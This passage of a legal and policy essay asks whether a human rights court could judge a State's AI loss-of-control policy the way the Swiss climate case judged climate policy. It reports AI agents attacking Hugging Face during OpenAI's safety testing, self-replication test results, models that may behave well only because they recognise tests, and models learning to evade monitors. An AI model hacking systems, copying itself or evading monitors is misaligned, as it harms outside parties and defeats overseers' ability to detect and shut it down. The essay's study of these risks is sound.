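There are a few exceptions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an earlier white paper, compares the cyber thresholds of leading developers. One developer, Magic, mentions a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover unknown software flaws. But applying even this figure requires knowing what the search would have cost without AI. Participants in the later workshop expected such baselines to become harder to obtain, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that outsiders cannot see.

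### What testers have measured

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, divide self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering the four abilities in the table above. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. In 15 of the 20 groups, it had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. When only the hardest version of each task was counted, it reached that level in nine groups.

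"At least once in ten attempts" is a generous standard. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 50% chance of meeting it succeeds in only about 7% of single attempts, because 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.07. The 50% figure matters when nobody is watching the model, because it can keep trying. If the safeguards raise an alarm at the first failed attempt, the 7% figure is the relevant one.

At about the same time, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could already replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. This result is much more alarming, but the two findings are compatible. The Fudan systems only had to start a working copy on machines the researchers had provided, without finding money, passing identity checks or getting past a company's security. Because both teams were testing "self-replication", a State could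 choose the test that gave the answer it preferred.

All the models in these two studies are now old. The British institute, AISI, has the means to repeat such work, since its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are struggling with the pace of development and the sharply rising cost of computing power, while capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

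The most thorough outside measurement concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measure was an index of model capabilities. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

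| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up plausibly caused by AI. That figure lies within both ranges, so we cannot tell from the data alone whether the company had crossed it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work.

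The wording of the conclusion matters a good deal when a result is this close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, while the private version called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

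The public has a number but must take most of the evidence for it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers accelerate. Preventing that serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but it is also a legitimate safety concern.

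The number also depends heavily on which quantity the threshold refers to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows this with a rough calculation. Cotra works at METR, but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material. Better models come from more computing power and from better algorithms. If overall progress doubles while computing power grows as before, the algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor:

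(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra estimates that researchers' work would today have to speed up perhaps tenfold to double overall progress. A threshold of "twice as fast" would therefore be crossed much earlier if it applied to researchers' work than if it applied to overall progress. The estimate rests on simple assumptions and is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with the estimate but only weakly supports it. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

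**Oversight.** Research acceleration is at most a warning sign for loss of control. Britain's AISI has studied whether people or other AI systems would catch a model that did something undesirable, which is closer to the goal itself. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. This matters because developers rely on monitors to stop an agent before it causes harm (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

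This finding has no threshold, but it may be more useful to a court than many scores that have one. It concerns what people can still do about a model, comes from a government body, and shows a trend. It also casts doubt on the other measurements, because testers need oversight to interpret test results and developers need it to act on them. Unlike thermometers, which stay reliable as the planet warms, the tools for measuring control over AI may become less reliable as the danger increases.

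### Whether AI could have a number after all

Computing power is the easiest candidate to count. States could agree to cap the number of operations used to train any model. Finke builds a hypothetical treaty around such a cap, but notes that it would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would continue to improve.

In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. After three years, a developer could get 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much out of the same permitted amount of training. To hold capabilities steady, States would have to cut the cap to a third every year, or faster if AI speeds up the research. States would need to know how quickly algorithms are improving, but the companies hold most of that information.

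Regulators can use a compute limit to decide which models to examine, as under EU law. But as a protective goal, the limit would become outdated almost at once, because a training run of a given size produces a more capable model every year. A carbon budget doesn't have this problem, since a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2030 warms the planet about as much as one emitted in 2020.

**Accident limits.** Nuclear regulators also use numbers alongside their qualitative goals. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency has proposed that severe core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation at existing reactors, and less than once in 100,000 years at future ones. A State could in principle set a similar limit for loss of control.

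Engineers cannot observe a reactor for 100,000 years, so they calculate such probabilities from its parts. Jackson and colleagues recount that the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply this method on a large scale. If a pump fails once in 1,000 attempts and so does its backup, both fail together once in a million, provided that no single event, such as a flood, can disable both. The method requires engineers to know the parts, how they fail and how the failures are connected. It is a poor fit for large language models without major changes, because they work in open-ended settings, for reasons that are hard to inspect, and can fail in ways that hide the error.

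The alternative is to test the whole model many times and count the failures. The mathematics is short. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a lucky run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer therefore needs about three million trials without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

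Three million trials are feasible for short tasks. If each takes ten minutes and 1,000 run at the same time, the developer needs about three weeks. Dangers that develop slowly take far longer to test. Testing whether a model tries to escape at any point during a month of work would take three million months, or 250,000 years, of running time, which the developer would have to spread over a vast number of copies.

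Interpreting the result is the harder problem. It applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and three million slight variations on one task don't count as three million independent trials. If the model behaves well because it recognises the tests, the developer has measured its behaviour under observation precisely but learned little about how it behaves otherwise. A new version of the model would require new trials. Even a true failure rate of one in a million might be too high, since a model that performs ten million tasks a day would fail about ten times a day.

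Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people know when they are getting close to one. For cyberattacks, they propose calculating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that lead to it. The network can combine test results, incident reports and expert estimates, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives. Their white paper applies the method to phishing, where criminals trick people into revealing passwords.

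An invented example for self-replication shows both the appeal and the difficulty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is able to copy itself, a 1% chance that it tries if it is able, a 10% chance that it then finds an opening, and a 20% chance that its copies survive attempts to delete them:

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

But a model that is good enough to copy itself is probably also better than average at finding openings and hiding copies. If those two probabilities are really 50% and 80%, the combined probability becomes 1 in 500, twenty times higher. A Bayesian network can represent such connections, which is its main advantage over simple multiplication. Someone still has to estimate them, and their number grows quickly, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that the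 factors are independent, which is rarely justified.

Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, and loss of control may well involve one, for example if developers improve a monitor and later models learn to evade it. The method therefore seems more promising for phishing, which has many past cases to learn from, than for loss of control, which has no close precedent. Building the network could still be worthwhile because analysts would have to write down their assumptions and would see which evidence is missing.

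Where data are scarce, the probabilities have to come from experts. Nuclear safety specialists and terrorism researchers also use expert judgement, but gathering it takes time and careful procedures. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no earlier data to calibrate against.

Finke considers having a council of experts estimate a risk, such as the probability of human extinction from AI over 25 years, and relaxing a treaty based on the estimate. This does well on accuracy because it would assess the danger directly. States might still reject the result, for example because they care more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI, or because they are willing to take more risk than the council. A State that agreed in advance to follow the forecast would also give up a good deal of sovereignty.

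Finke recommends that states limit AI development for a fixed period and set up a new organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, rather than adopt a figure. Leaving the conditions open at first would have precedent, since none of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey specifies particular criteria for ending the treaty entirely. The new organisation would also interpret the vague goal, which may be more useful at this stage than a number that few people believe.

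### Who could say that a line was crossed

OpenAI was testing its agents for safety when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether they crossed a red line depends on how the line is worded. Under the Beijing statement's line on cyberattacks, someone would have to decide whether the harm was serious enough. The incident was probably not a loss of control under a definition that requires control to be very hard to regain, but it arguably was under the broader definition in the EU's code of practice.

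OpenAI was the obvious party to decide first whether a line had been crossed, since it had the records and its own thresholds. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it did not know what its agents had done until a week after the breach. A rule that requires a developer to stop when a model crosses a line does not help until the developer notices.

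METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, later published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested and limited to the events of 7 to 13 July. The two organisations could establish facts about those events but had no authority to rule on them.

Public authorities were not much better placed. The European Commission could not enforce its rules for the most capable models until 2 August. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could ask whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, but not whether that framework allowed too much risk. Britain's AISI has the technical skill, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Police and courts could treat the break-in as an ordinary computer crime, but they would then be asking who was to blame for it, not whether people had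 kept control.

The incident had consequences beyond OpenAI's pause in training. On 23 July two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the breach as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. They would also have to report events including 10 or more deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and loss of control.

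However, developers would have to report these events only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Read literally, this could exempt the incident that the bill's sponsors cite. This may be because the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The exemption has a sensible purpose, because developers should not hesitate to look for dangerous behaviour. A better version would exempt whatever a model does inside the test environment until the effects reach anyone outside it.

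## Judging a State against a qualitative AI goal

A human rights court can judge a State's AI policy without deciding whether a particular system has crossed a line. In the Swiss climate case, the judges examined Switzerland's laws and targets and found a violation, even though none of the individual applicants had shown enough personal harm. A lawyer could ask a court to examine AI laws in the same way.

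No court appears to have applied the climate test to AI yet, so a lawyer would have to construct the argument. The lawyer would first have to show that States have a duty to prevent loss of control. The judges would then need a way to tell whether a State's goal is ambitious enough.

### A duty to prevent an AI catastrophe

Few legal scholars have written about this duty. Voeneky (2018), in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, pointed out that debates about extreme risks from technology had left out human rights law, and asked whether it could be one of the pillars for governing them. Bajgar and Horenovsky want AI systems themselves to respect a minimum of widely accepted rights, such as the rights to life and property, and leave the duty to actively help people to the State. Their proposal could guide developers, but it does not settle what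 a State owes its residents when a developer fails.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the fullest argument that States have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is. The argument rests on the precautionary principle, which says that if harm could be serious or irreversible, a State should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone protection. Druzin and colleagues consider this a general principle of international law and argue that it also shapes the right to life. They note that a State's duty to protect life covers even threats that no human creates.

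Some of their best evidence is a 2019 text by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the global treaty on civil and political rights. The Committee holds that States must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, and can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a complaint by Torres Strait islanders, the Committee considered the effects of sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But most of its members found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act.

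The Strasbourg cases set two thresholds for when a State must act. When someone threatens a particular person, the State has to act only if it knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. For dangerous activities, such as running a reservoir close to people's homes, the duty applies even while the danger is only potential. The second threshold fits the development of advanced AI better, since the danger comes from an activity that the State could regulate in advance.

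The argument is persuasive but limited. A European State that knows about the risk of losing control of AI probably has to investigate it and have some rules. The argument does not establish how strict those rules must be, because Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open and invite others to work it out.

### Translating the five criteria

Under paragraph 550 of the Swiss judgment, the judges ask whether the authorities have had "due regard" to five needs. The first is for a timeline to carbon neutrality and a quantified limit on emissions until then. An AI law could instead describe the result it protects, for example: *No one may develop or operate an advanced AI system unless people can reliably correct it and shut it down.*

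A country can approach carbon neutrality gradually, but a goal of keeping AI under control would have to apply from the start, with a timeline only for when particular duties begin. The goal must also be in binding law. The European Court of Human Rights requires climate targets to form part of the national legal framework, so including the AI goal only in a government strategy would not be enough. To judge whether the goal's wording is adequate, the court could look to the Council of Europe's own AI treaty. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an academic article about the treaty, argues that the treaty's principles, which include oversight and risk management, can guide the development of human rights standards.

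In climate policy, intermediate targets show whether a State is on its way to the final one. Since nobody knows in which year a dangerous ability will appear, the stages of an AI law would have to follow what models can do. For self-replication, they could look like this:

1. A model completes some of the necessary steps in tests. The developer registers it, protects its weights and gives the regulator access.
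2. The model completes all the steps with human help. The regulator must approve a safety case before the developer uses the model widely, even internally.
3. The model completes all the steps unaided. The developer may run it only in a sealed facility until the regulator is satisfied that people could find and stop every copy.

The judges would only have to find that these stages are capable "in principle" of reaching the overall goal, not that they are the best possible. Climate targets are held to the same standard, and it would leave a State plenty of choice.

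But the stages have to be ahead of the models. If the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow by a factor of 11 to 64 while a parliament takes two years to pass a law. A law written for today's models could be obsolete before anyone has to comply with it. Switzerland lost partly because it had no target for 2025 to 2030. An AI law would have an equivalent gap if the leading models had already passed its highest stage.

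A State also has to show whether it is meeting its targets. For AI, company reports would be weak evidence because the companies have a stake in the result. Independent test results, shutdown drills, incident records and a list of cases in which the regulator refused permission would be stronger evidence. Some of this material could help criminals or competitors, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's findings. The Swiss judgment requires States to give the public access to the conclusions of relevant studies, which suggests a compromise in which a regulator publishes its conclusions but keeps the dangerous details of its tests confidential.

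Updating is harder to check without numbers. A State that changes "reliably shut down" to "make reasonable efforts to shut down" visibly weakens its goal, but a change in the tests is much less visible. One solution would be to run the old and new tests on the same models. If models that failed the old test pass the new one, the regulator should have to explain why. Reviews would also have to be far more frequent than the ten-yearly reviews of nuclear installations, and an incident or an unexpectedly capable model should trigger an extra one.

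The last criterion, acting in good time and in an appropriate and consistent way, applies to AI with little change. A court can compare when a government learned of a danger with when it acted. It can also check whether a ministry publicly supports human control while exempting its own AI systems from the rules.

### Two invented States

Alvia and Brenland are imaginary members of the Council of Europe. Each has one company that trains advanced models. Hospitals and banks in both countries also rely on foreign models.

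Alvia signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, and its ministers regularly call at the United Nations for human control of AI. Its national strategy promises "trustworthy AI". It has no law on advanced models, and nobody in its government tests them.

Brenland has put the goal of reliable correction and shutdown into law, along with the three stages above and similar ones for other dangers. An independent regulator tests models before a developer uses them widely or releases them, and can forbid either. The law contains no figure for acceptable risk.

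| What the judges would examine | Alvia | Brenland |
|---|---|---|
| A goal in binding law | None | Yes, in words |
| Stages ahead of the models' abilities | None | Three, with the highest not yet reached |
| Evidence of compliance | Whatever the company publishes | Independent tests and shutdown drills |
| Updating | Nothing to update | Every six months, and after incidents |
| Timely and consistent action | Three years of statements since Bletchley | Yes, if the regulator uses its powers |
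| Probable result | Violation | No violation |

Alvia would probably lose once the judges accepted that it had a duty. Its best defence is that States may choose their means, and that its general laws on computer crime and defective products already offer some protection. However, Alvia has never examined whether those laws would work against an AI system that nobody controls. As in the mudslide case, the freedom to choose means does not excuse a State for doing nothing. Alvia would therefore lose even if weak international consensus gave it a wide margin of appreciation over its goals.

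The declarations might even hurt Alvia. They do not protect anyone, but they prove that the government knew about the danger.

Brenland would probably win. The applicants could argue that the third stage is too lenient because it allows a company to keep a model that can copy itself. Experts for the two sides would disagree about whether a sealed facility is safe, and the judges would have no number, such as a carbon budget, against which to check either opinion. They would most likely accept a choice that the regulator had explained and based on current evidence.

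Small changes to the facts could alter this result. Suppose the company's new model reaches the second stage, and the minister for the economy waives the safety case because a foreign competitor is about to release a similar product. Brenland would then have a good law but fail to apply it. The European Court of Human Rights requires States to enforce their protective rules in practice, so it could find a violation without deciding where the stages should be.

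Or suppose Brenland's law covered only a permanent and worldwide loss of control. International declarations would not clearly show that this goal is too low, but Article 8 of the Convention might, because it protects much more than survival. The goal would not cover an escaped AI system that closed hospitals for a month, which is a kind of harm Article 8 is meant to prevent. The judges could find the goal too low on this basis without a number.

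### The missing figure

Paragraphs 570 to 573 are the hardest for this approach, because there the judges doubted that a climate framework could be effective without quantifying national emissions limits. Both sides in an AI case could use this passage. Alvia would argue that the whole test depends on numbers, so judges cannot apply it to an unquantified danger. People suing Brenland would argue that a State has to quantify the risk it accepts, and that Brenland has not even tried.

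The best reply to both is in the same judgment. Paragraphs 538 and 547 require States to fit their rules to the specific features of an activity and its risks. Quantification suits climate change because States have to share out a total, but control over AI involves no comparable total. The judges had already adapted the principles from their older environmental cases because they thought climate change differed from local pollution, so they could hardly object in principle to adapting them again for AI.

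Paragraph 539 offers further support by allowing States to make complex environmental decisions without "comprehensive and measurable data" on every aspect, a principle from a case about night flights at Heathrow. This gives Brenland only limited help, because the same paragraph requires that harmful effects can be predicted and evaluated in advance, which is often impossible for advanced AI. Read strictly, though, that requirement is a reason to hesitate before allowing the activity, and hardly justifies leaving it unregulated until someone finds a suitable unit of measurement.

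The Court may still require figures where a State can obtain them. NUP (2026), a report from Neapolis University Pafos in Cyprus, explains that the Court required assessments of fossil-fuel projects to quantify all expected emissions, even in a later case that concerned only procedure. Brenland should therefore expect questions about what it has measured.

A State's regulator could report how many models it had tested, how often monitors caught forbidden behaviour, and how quickly operators could stop a system. Suppose operators succeed within ten minutes in 38 of 40 drills. The observed failure rate is 5%, but with so few drills the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. This figure is evidence about whether people can shut the system down, but it does not define how much control is enough, and a State would be mistaken to make success in 95% of drills its goal.

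A State that combined a goal stated in words with measurements of this kind would have a reasonable answer to paragraphs 570 to 573. If it refused to measure anything because control is a qualitative idea, its argument would be much like Switzerland's claim that there was no established method for a carbon budget.

### What a State's share would be

The climate judgment relies on every State having its own share of responsibility. This is easy to accept for emissions, which mix in the same atmosphere. With AI, one uncontrolled system might cause a catastrophe no matter how careful everyone else has been.

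However, the risks from separate developers also add up, at least roughly. Suppose 20 countries each host one developer, and each developer has a 1% chance per year of catastrophically losing control. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%

If one country eliminates its own risk, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17.4%. The difference is small but real, as it would be if the country cut its emissions.

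The analogy fails in two other ways. Switzerland could claim a fair share of the remaining CO2, but no State can claim a right to a 1% chance of catastrophe. A court would therefore have no share to calculate and would have to ask whether each State adequately protects people on its own territory. Developers' risks may also be very unequal. If one developer has a 15% chance of losing control and the other 19 have a 0.1% chance each, the careful countries can do little at home to reduce the total risk.

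Those countries would still not be excused. The European Court of Human Rights can hold a State responsible for failing to take a reasonable measure that "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", without proof that the measure would have prevented the harm. The Court also bases each State's duties on that State's own capabilities, not on what others do. This second principle is weaker for AI, because the Court took it largely from the climate treaties, and no AI treaty divides responsibility in the same way.

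Most frontier developers are outside the Council of Europe, and Europeans cannot sue the United States or China in Strasbourg. They generally cannot sue a neighbouring European State there either. In *Duarte Agostinho*, decided on the same day as the Swiss case, a group of young people from Portugal complained about 33 States, and the judges held that the 32 States other than Portugal had no jurisdiction over them under the Convention. Druzin and colleagues explain that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights takes a broader view and can hold a State responsible for serious environmental damage that activities on its territory cause abroad. Under the Strasbourg approach, an Alvian can complain only about what Alvia has done.

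Suppose Alvia's one AI company moves to California. The government can no longer inspect its laboratory, but Alvian hospitals, banks and power companies will still use its models. Alvia can require these organisations to keep a way of working without AI, and can prohibit foreign models that nobody has independently tested. An escaped model would need computers to run on, some of which may be in Alvian data centres. The State can require data centre owners to check who is renting their computers and to shut down suspicious programs quickly.

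Measures like these resemble the steps to adapt to unavoidable warming that the Swiss judgment requires alongside emissions cuts. They may be the larger part of the duty for a country with no AI developers.

Some of these countries also have influence over AI development. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that Volker Türk addressed his call for red lines to countries in AI's supply chains as well as those that host AI. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch government would therefore not be very convincing if it said it had no power over frontier AI, although Moldova's government would be.

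Cooperation is the only contribution every State can make. Druzin and colleagues derive a duty to cooperate from the precautionary principle, and cite a dispute in which an international tribunal ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant. Alvia could share incident reports, pay for joint testing and support a treaty. It could also complain about the United States to the UN Human Rights Committee, which can hear complaints between States. But the Committee cannot impose sanctions, and the United States denies that its human rights duties extend to people abroad.

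A court could reasonably demand these measures because they could limit the damage in Alvia, even though they would do little to stop an accident in a Californian laboratory. It could not reasonably blame Alvia for failing to control a company that Alvia has no power to regulate.

### Uncertain harm and the missing victim

By the time the Swiss case reached the European Court of Human Rights, heatwaves had killed people and scientists could explain why. A catastrophic loss of control over AI has never happened, and some experts think it never will.

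A State has a duty to investigate a risk even when the harm is uncertain. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a father and son lived near a gold mine that used cyanide. They could not prove that the mine had made the son's asthma worse, but the court still found a violation of Article 8. As Druzin and colleagues note, Romania had failed to evaluate the risks seriously and to inform the public, and the court cited the precautionary principle in support. An applicant in an AI case could cite *Tătar* to demand independent testing and public reporting, even if nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

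Expensive restrictions are harder to justify. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present, because the benefits of AI are certain and the danger is not. In reply, they cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of excessive precaution. Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can determine, but wants governments to choose the least costly way of achieving it.

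This reply works well for relatively cheap measures such as tests, incident reports and shutdown drills. If they prove unnecessary, a country has lost some money and time. A long halt to AI development could delay new medicines, so a State would need stronger evidence before judges could say that it had to order one. The three-stage law in Brenland fits this pattern, because it imposes heavier burdens only as the evidence of danger grows.

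Finding an applicant may be the biggest obstacle. The Convention does not let people challenge a policy simply because they think it is bad. To complain about climate policy, an individual must show very high exposure to the harm and a pressing need for personal protection. The four Swiss women failed this test, even though some had heart or lung conditions that made heatwaves dangerous. A former French mayor failed because he had moved away from the area threatened by flooding.

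A worldwide loss of control would threaten everyone, so no applicant could claim to be especially exposed. Complaints about future harm also succeed only in highly exceptional cases, and the European Court of Human Rights will not accept "mere suspicion or conjecture". Oddly, everyone in Europe might therefore face the same grave danger without any individual being able to complain about it.

People who have already suffered harm would have a much better chance in court. If an escaped AI agent disabled a hospital and a patient died, the family could complain that the State had no adequate rules, as the relatives of those who died at the Istanbul rubbish tip did. The judges would then have to examine the State's framework for controlling AI. Such a case would help only if the courts still functioned after the first serious accident.

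An association might be able to complain earlier, as the Swiss one did. It could argue that an irreversible loss of control would bind every later generation, and that children and people not yet born cannot vote against it. The argument is good, but the Court refused associations the same access in the Italian waste case.

A national court may therefore hear the first AI case of this kind. The Netherlands, Belgium and France already let associations bring climate cases, and the Dutch courts relied on the Convention in *Urgenda* years before the Swiss judgment. Where national rules are stricter, applicants may be able to rely on the right of access to a court. Wewerinke-Singh argues that a country may now violate that right if it turns away a well-founded climate claim solely because the applicant lacks a personal interest. It is unclear whether the same applies to AI, for the same reason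 as in Strasbourg.

### Reviewing only the procedure

Even if a case got this far, many people would object to judges making AI policy. OpenAI raised a version of this objection in an American lawsuit, arguing that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's article in Scientific American, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

The Strasbourg judges accept part of the objection. They say that elected authorities are usually better placed to make policy, especially where opinions in a democracy differ widely, but that a policy affecting people's rights is also a legal matter. *Multilayered Non-Majoritarianism*, an article about European climate cases, describes the two European courts as "institutional counterweights" to national politics.

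Judges acting as a counterweight still need a standard, and the objection to their role is stronger for AI. They could tell Switzerland to take its own climate commitments seriously, but States have promised much less about AI, so judges would have to supply more of the standard themselves. On the other hand, voters can replace a government whose AI policy was merely expensive, while an election may not help once people have lost control of AI. That is a good reason for judges to check whether a State protects people's ability to correct and stop AI systems, though not to review every AI subsidy.

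A more modest option is to review only how a government reached its decision. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights considered oil and gas exploration licences that Norway granted in 2016. Loyens & Loeff's *The core of the Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway ruling* explains that a State must assess the environmental effects of a potentially dangerous activity before authorising it. According to the Court's own summary, *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025), the assessment must be adequate, timely and comprehensive, made in good faith and based on the best available science.

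Norway had postponed the full assessment, including emissions from exported oil, until companies applied to start production. *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* (Heri and Jamali, 2025) reports that the judges unanimously found no violation. They did not consider the delay inherently wrong, since people could still challenge a project before production began.

A similar duty for AI would be fairly easy to apply. Judges would ask whether the government had commissioned an independent study, published its conclusions and listened to the public, all before the danger arose. They would not need to decide how much control is enough. Such a ruling would also stay relevant longer than one about a particular threshold, because several generations of AI models can appear during a single case. The Swiss case was before the Strasbourg court for more than three years.

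The Norwegian model suits AI less well, however, because in most of Europe a company can train and release a model without permission. Oil drilling in Norway requires a permit, so the State can carry out an assessment before granting one. For AI, judges would have to attach the duty to assess to other decisions, such as permits for data centres, or hold that the absence of any approval procedure is itself a violation. The older cases support the second option, because they require States to regulate the licensing and supervision of dangerous activities.

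Timing is the other difficulty. Norway could wait to assess an oil field's emissions because a field emits little before production starts. But an AI model may be dangerous during training or while only its developer is using it, so an assessment just before release would come too late.

Procedural review would give the same results as the full test for Alvia, which has never studied the danger, and for Brenland, which studies it constantly. But suppose Alvia commissions an excellent report, and the experts find that the country's AI company could not reliably shut down its newest model. The government publishes the report and holds public hearings, but passes no law. Its procedure was faultless, so a court that reviewed only procedure would have to rule in Alvia's favor.

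The full climate test would not allow this, because it requires a goal and measures that could achieve it. A court reluctant to apply that test could stay close to procedural review but also require the government to explain how its decision protects people from the dangers its own experts have found. Brenland could give that explanation, but Alvia could not. The judges would still not have to choose Brenland's thresholds for it.
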